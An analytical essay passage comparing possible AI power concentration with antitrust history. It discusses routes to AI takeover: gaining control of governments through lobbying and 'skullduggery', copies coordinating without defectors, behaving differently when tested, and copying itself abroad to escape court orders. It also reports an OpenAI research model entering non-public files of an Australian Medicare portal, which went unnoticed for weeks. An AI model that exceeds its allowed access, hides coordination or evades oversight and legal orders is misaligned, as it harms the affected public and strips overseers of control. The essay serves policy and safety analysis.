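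A similar point undid an influential argument from 2019. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries advancing together, a scenario known as a soft takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this picture but argued that one project might still gain the ability to take over the world. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the others could probably have conquered them. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough. A company could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Kokotajlo put the chance of this at 30 percent or more.

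In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("decisive strategic advantage"), Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the argument. A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. If a company is 100 discoveries ahead and its rivals make 50 a year, it is two years ahead. Once the rivals make 500 a year, the same 100 discoveries are a lead of only about ten weeks. A company that makes only a small fraction of all discoveries would therefore struggle to keep a lead of several years. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research could probably manage it.

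Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could. A company that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the money it could earn from them, so it has less to spend on computing power and other companies' technology. Competitors that trade should therefore overtake it.

Kokotajlo replied that the company would not need to fight a government. It might gain control of one through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery," perhaps after AI systems had taken control of the company itself. A mild example of such influence in antitrust history is the letter that the president of Bell Laboratories drafted for the Defense Department, though it did not come close to giving AT&T control of the government.

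### Companies without conflicting interests

Companies usually stop growing at some point, even when a larger size would lower their costs. One reason is that employees have interests of their own, so managers have to monitor them, and the company has to monitor the managers. The cost of this monitoring rises faster than the number of people involved.

Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would remove much of this limit. If every worker in a company were a copy of one system that wanted what the chief executive wanted, the copies could tell each other the truth. The company could then grow far larger than any company run by people.

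It could also absorb monopolies in other industries, with some benefit to customers. Suppose nobody would buy a product at $100, and each dollar off the price sells one more unit. One monopoly makes the key part for $20, and another turns it into the finished product at no further cost. If each sets its own most profitable price, the part costs $60 and the product costs $80. They sell 20 units and earn $1,200 between them. If they merge, the most profitable price for the product is $60. They sell 40 units and earn $1,600.

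If a merger lowers prices for customers and raises profits for the owners, an antitrust official would have a good reason to approve it. But a long series of such mergers could put a dangerously large share of the economy under one owner, even if each merger deserved approval.

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the economic argument compelling but expected existing institutions, mainly antitrust law, to keep companies from becoming too powerful. He worried more about governments using AI to escape control by voters. Dai answered that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies make them poorer. If giant AI-run companies made a country richer, it would have less reason to keep the limits, and competition with other countries would push it to drop them. Dai added that the limits also exist because the public fears concentrated power, and that this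 fear would remain.

They also disagreed about whether merger law covers monopolies in different industries. Dai thought it might not, and Shah guessed that courts would follow the spirit of the law, though neither claimed to know. American law covers mergers between companies that do not compete directly, but the government must still show that a merger is likely to reduce competition, which would be difficult in the example above.

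Another participant in the discussion estimated that the US government runs about ten years behind technology. An AI company might gain unprecedented power in two or three years, then capture officials or make them irrelevant before they had decided what to do. Shah found this plausible but said he would bet against it. The ten-year figure was a rough guess based on news stories, but it fits the antitrust record reasonably well. Microsoft and Google had each been dominant for about 13 years when the government filed the suits that led to a remedy.

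Shah also doubted at first that conflicting interests were the main problem in large companies. In his experience, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Copies of one AI would still have to pass information to each other, and some would know things that others did not. Dai replied that the company could run its divisions almost like separate businesses, and pointed to a list of common inefficiencies that seemed to come mostly from conflicting interests. Shah agreed that conflicting interests were probably the much larger problem, which strengthens Dai's case that AI-run companies could grow very large.

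### Growth that antitrust law does not cover

The law professor Daniel Crane, who also studied Standard Oil's rebates, is more pessimistic about antitrust. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024), he expects AI and other new technologies to produce a few giant companies that the law can do little about. Merger control would stay effective longest, because companies have to ask permission to merge, but it would not stop a company that can keep growing without buying others.

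Crane gives the example of an ice cream machine on a beach. An AI sets the machine's prices, and the owner tells it to maximize profit without ever charging less than the cost of making one more ice cream. The AI learns to cut the price almost to cost whenever another vendor appears, and other vendors learn to stay away. The usual test for predatory pricing is whether prices are below cost, so the AI's pricing passes. Nobody told the AI to drive out competitors, and the steps by which it learned to do so are hard to follow.

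Politics may also favor the large companies. Crane argues that voters will pay to keep economic power dispersed, but only up to a point. If an AI-run company makes everything much cheaper, stopping its growth will seem to cost voters a lot.

Crane admits that people have made this kind of prediction before. Around 1900, many economists thought large fixed costs made monopoly or collusion inevitable in much of manufacturing, and they were wrong. The AI market of 2026 also looks little like the one Crane describes, since several developers compete and cheaper models catch up within months.

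Crane expects antitrust law to survive for at least another generation, largely through inertia, and then to give way to rules about what an AI may aim for. For example, a regulator might require a company's AI to maximize the welfare of society instead of profit. Crane thinks this is feasible because people have to state an AI's goals explicitly, so the goals are easy to read even when the AI's reasoning is not.

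*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a modern AI agent's goals come from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and that nobody fully controls or observes the result. If so, a regulator could approve an AI's official objective without learning what the system would actually do.

### Rights, suspicion and an owner that nobody registers

Governments have some advantages over an AI that they did not have over Standard Oil. The law does not let an AI own property or demand a hearing in its own name, and the company that runs it can switch it off without first proving a case in court. People are also more suspicious of AI than they were of Standard Oil's cheap kerosene. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a possible future in which AI systems pursue their own aims but never gain much power, because they cannot hold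 property or vote and people distrust them. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future.) Competition authorities have also looked into AI partnerships, chips and cloud services unusually early, before any AI developer was clearly dominant.

Most of these advantages disappear if the AI works through a person or company that does have rights. Suppose the government orders a retailer to switch off the AI that runs its warehouses. The retailer can appeal, and has good reason to if the AI is profitable. Its lawyers would then in effect be defending the AI, and the case could take as long as any other.

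Officials would also need to know which AI they were dealing with. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

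Antitrust law depends heavily on knowing who owns what. Under Australia's new merger rules, officials add up a buyer's purchases over three years, but only if they know the buyer is the same. If 20 copies of an AI ran 20 companies with different owners on paper, and each company bought one competitor, officials would not add the purchases together. The standard measure of concentration, the HHI, would fail in the same way. Twenty independent companies with 5 percent of a market each give an HHI of 500, which looks very competitive. If one system directed all of them, the correct figure would be 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

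But companies can run on the same model and still be separate businesses. Each copy normally works for its own customer, and two copies may compete with each other. An agency that treated every user of a popular model as part of one company would wrongly find many monopolies. To treat users as one company, it would need evidence that their copies were coordinating, which is much harder to get than a list of who uses which model.

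Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation," owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It could hold property and sign contracts, but the law would recognize its actions only if they carried its secure digital certificate. Officials could then trace each action to an owner, and courts would have assets to seize if the corporation caused harm. They argue that the AI systems would obey the law to protect those assets, whether or not they cared about the law itself.

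The proposal would make it easier to see an AI accumulating resources, but it would also give AI systems a legal way to control property, much as New Jersey's holding companies did for Standard Oil. The incentive to obey depends on courts being able to collect what the corporation owes, which they might be unable to do once a system had become powerful enough.

Existing legal categories may also hide the problem. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that lawmakers keep treating AI as something familiar, such as a product or a platform. Regulators then check particular uses, often after developers have made the important design choices, and may not see how much influence a system has gained overall. The paper suggests treating some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. That might lead officials to ask how much an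 AI controls in total, but it could also help a company blame its software for the company's own decisions.

### What corporations can and cannot show

Grace uses corporations to challenge the argument that powerful AI is likely to end in disaster. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people generally want, can do things no individual can, and seek power. If those facts were enough to predict a takeover, corporations should already control the world. Instead they cause serious problems that other people and organizations have mostly contained. Anyone who thinks AI is different needs to explain which differences matter.

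Defenders of the argument have named several differences between a company and an advanced AI. A company is limited by how fast its people can think, and it can't copy its best engineer. Its executives may refuse to commit a crime that would benefit the company, because they would be the ones to go to prison. A company also deals with competitors, customers and governments whose people are as clever as its own. An advanced AI might think much faster than people, make as many copies of itself as it could find computers for, and rely on all of them to cooperate.

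The antitrust record suggests that conflicting interests inside an organization matter a great deal. Most of the cartels in the European auditors' study came to light because a member confessed. Copies of one AI might have no reason to confess. A commenter on Dai's post quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI would have "no disgruntled employees" for competitors to hire or bribe.

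However, investigators of an AI would have an advantage over those who investigated John D. Rockefeller, because with the developer's help they could copy the AI and see what it did in thousands of simulated situations. This works only if someone already has a reason to investigate and the AI behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere.

Another reply to Grace is that corporations are not the most powerful organizations people have created. Some governments have seized enormous power and caused disasters with it, and governments have built nuclear arsenals that no company could have kept. Corporations may look manageable largely because governments have restrained them.

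Grace's comparison shows that an organization can have goals and seek power without being uncontrollable. But several of the limits on companies exist because companies are made up of people, so those limits might not hold for an AI.

### The Medicare breach and incident deadlines

A 2026 case gives some idea of how quickly a company and a government notice when an AI does something it should not. On June 18, an OpenAI research model got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model reached public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) says that OpenAI found no evidence the model had reached individual patients' records.

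Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives most of the dates:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | June 18 | 0 |
| OpenAI finds the activity | Mid-August | About 58 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | September 10 | 84 |
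| The agency reads the email | September 11 | 85 |
| The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | September 15 | 89 |
| The agency asks OpenAI for details | September 22 | 96 |
| The press reports the breach | September 24 | 98 |

OpenAI discovered the breach only because another incident, in July, had led it to review its models' activity. It sent its notice to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts showing that the government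 was responsible for some of the delay.

In the big antitrust cases, officials usually noticed the problem fairly soon but took much longer to act. In this case, noticing took the most time. The company itself did not know what had happened for about the first 58 of the 84 days before OpenAI's notice.

American states have begun to set deadlines for reporting such events. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. If either deadline had applied from mid-August, Australia would have heard from OpenAI by about the end of that month, but the deadline would not have shortened the two months before OpenAI found the breach. The state laws do not require companies to notify foreign governments, and a breach this limited might not have counted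 as critical.

Deadlines like these would help even less with slow accumulation. The Medicare breach happened on a particular day and affected a particular agency, but when the AI in the earlier example opens its fifteenth business, nothing has gone wrong that anyone could report. A closer model is merger notification, which applies when a deal reaches a certain size, whether or not it looks harmful. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to report any system that controlled more than a set amount of money or computing power. It would have the same weakness as the merger threshold, since an owner could divide the holdings into parts small enough to avoid reporting.

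### Whether an order would still work

Standard Oil and AT&T both gave up most of their businesses when the law required it. They had good lawyers and influential friends, but they couldn't have stopped the government from seizing their property or imprisoning their executives. Standard got around the Ohio judgment without defying the court, by moving its legal ownership to New Jersey. An AI might be able to avoid a court order in a similar way, by copying itself to servers in a country that refused to enforce it.

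A large market share does not by itself put a company beyond a government's reach. Standard Oil controlled most of the country's oil refining, and the Supreme Court still broke it up. So even if an AI's share grew as fast as in the most extreme row of the growth table, its gains would not necessarily be irreversible. Something else would have to stop the government from acting, such as dependence on the AI, control over officials, or the loss of the government's superior force.

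Dependence is the easiest of these to imagine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is trying to persuade the world to stop developing ever more powerful AI, argues in its essay *Takeover Not Required* that an AI would not have to seize anything, because people would hand over control for good reasons. The essay compares two investment firms that use equally good trading software. The first has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the second simply follows the software. If the software is better than human traders, the second firm makes more trades and much more money.

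Withdrawing the AI then becomes painful. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and would save 100 without it, switching it off means 100 more deaths a week. MIRI also notes that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for a minute instead.

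The Edison story is weak evidence about emergencies, since nobody believed that a tribute was necessary. In 2020 governments closed much of the world economy within weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19, but they could point to people who were already dying. If an AI had only grown large and useful, governments would have much less harm to point to, and many voters would see shutting it down as the real danger.

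Competition would make a shutdown much easier. If the hospital could switch to another developer's model the next day, turning off the first one would cause little disruption. The difficulty of a shutdown therefore depends largely on whether businesses and governments can replace the AI they rely on, which was also an important question in the debate about AI as a natural monopoly. But a second supplier does not help if its system is dangerous in the same way.

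*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that competition also does not solve. In its scenario, businesses, governments and individuals replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and anyone who refuses falls behind. People gradually lose influence because institutions no longer need them. The scenario involves no AI trying to take over and no company with a monopoly.

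Wages and other payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of US national income for more than a century. Governments need workers to pay taxes, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. If AI did most of the work, governments could raise most of their money by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to care what citizens thought. The paper compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less responsive to their people. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence the rules that apply to them.

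Democracies look after many people whose labor they do not need, such as the retired. But retired people vote, many paid taxes for decades, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. It is hard to know whether that arrangement would last if hardly anyone worked.

This would also change the balance of force that made antitrust orders effective. A court order works because officials, and in the end police officers, carry it out. If AI systems did much of that work, a government might need the help of AI to enforce an order against AI. It would want to be sure that those systems reliably did what they were told before it depended on them.

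Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Officials could use these figures to spot a trend that market shares would not reveal, but antitrust law has no remedy for it. If a court split a dominant AI company into seven smaller ones, AI would still do the same share of the work.
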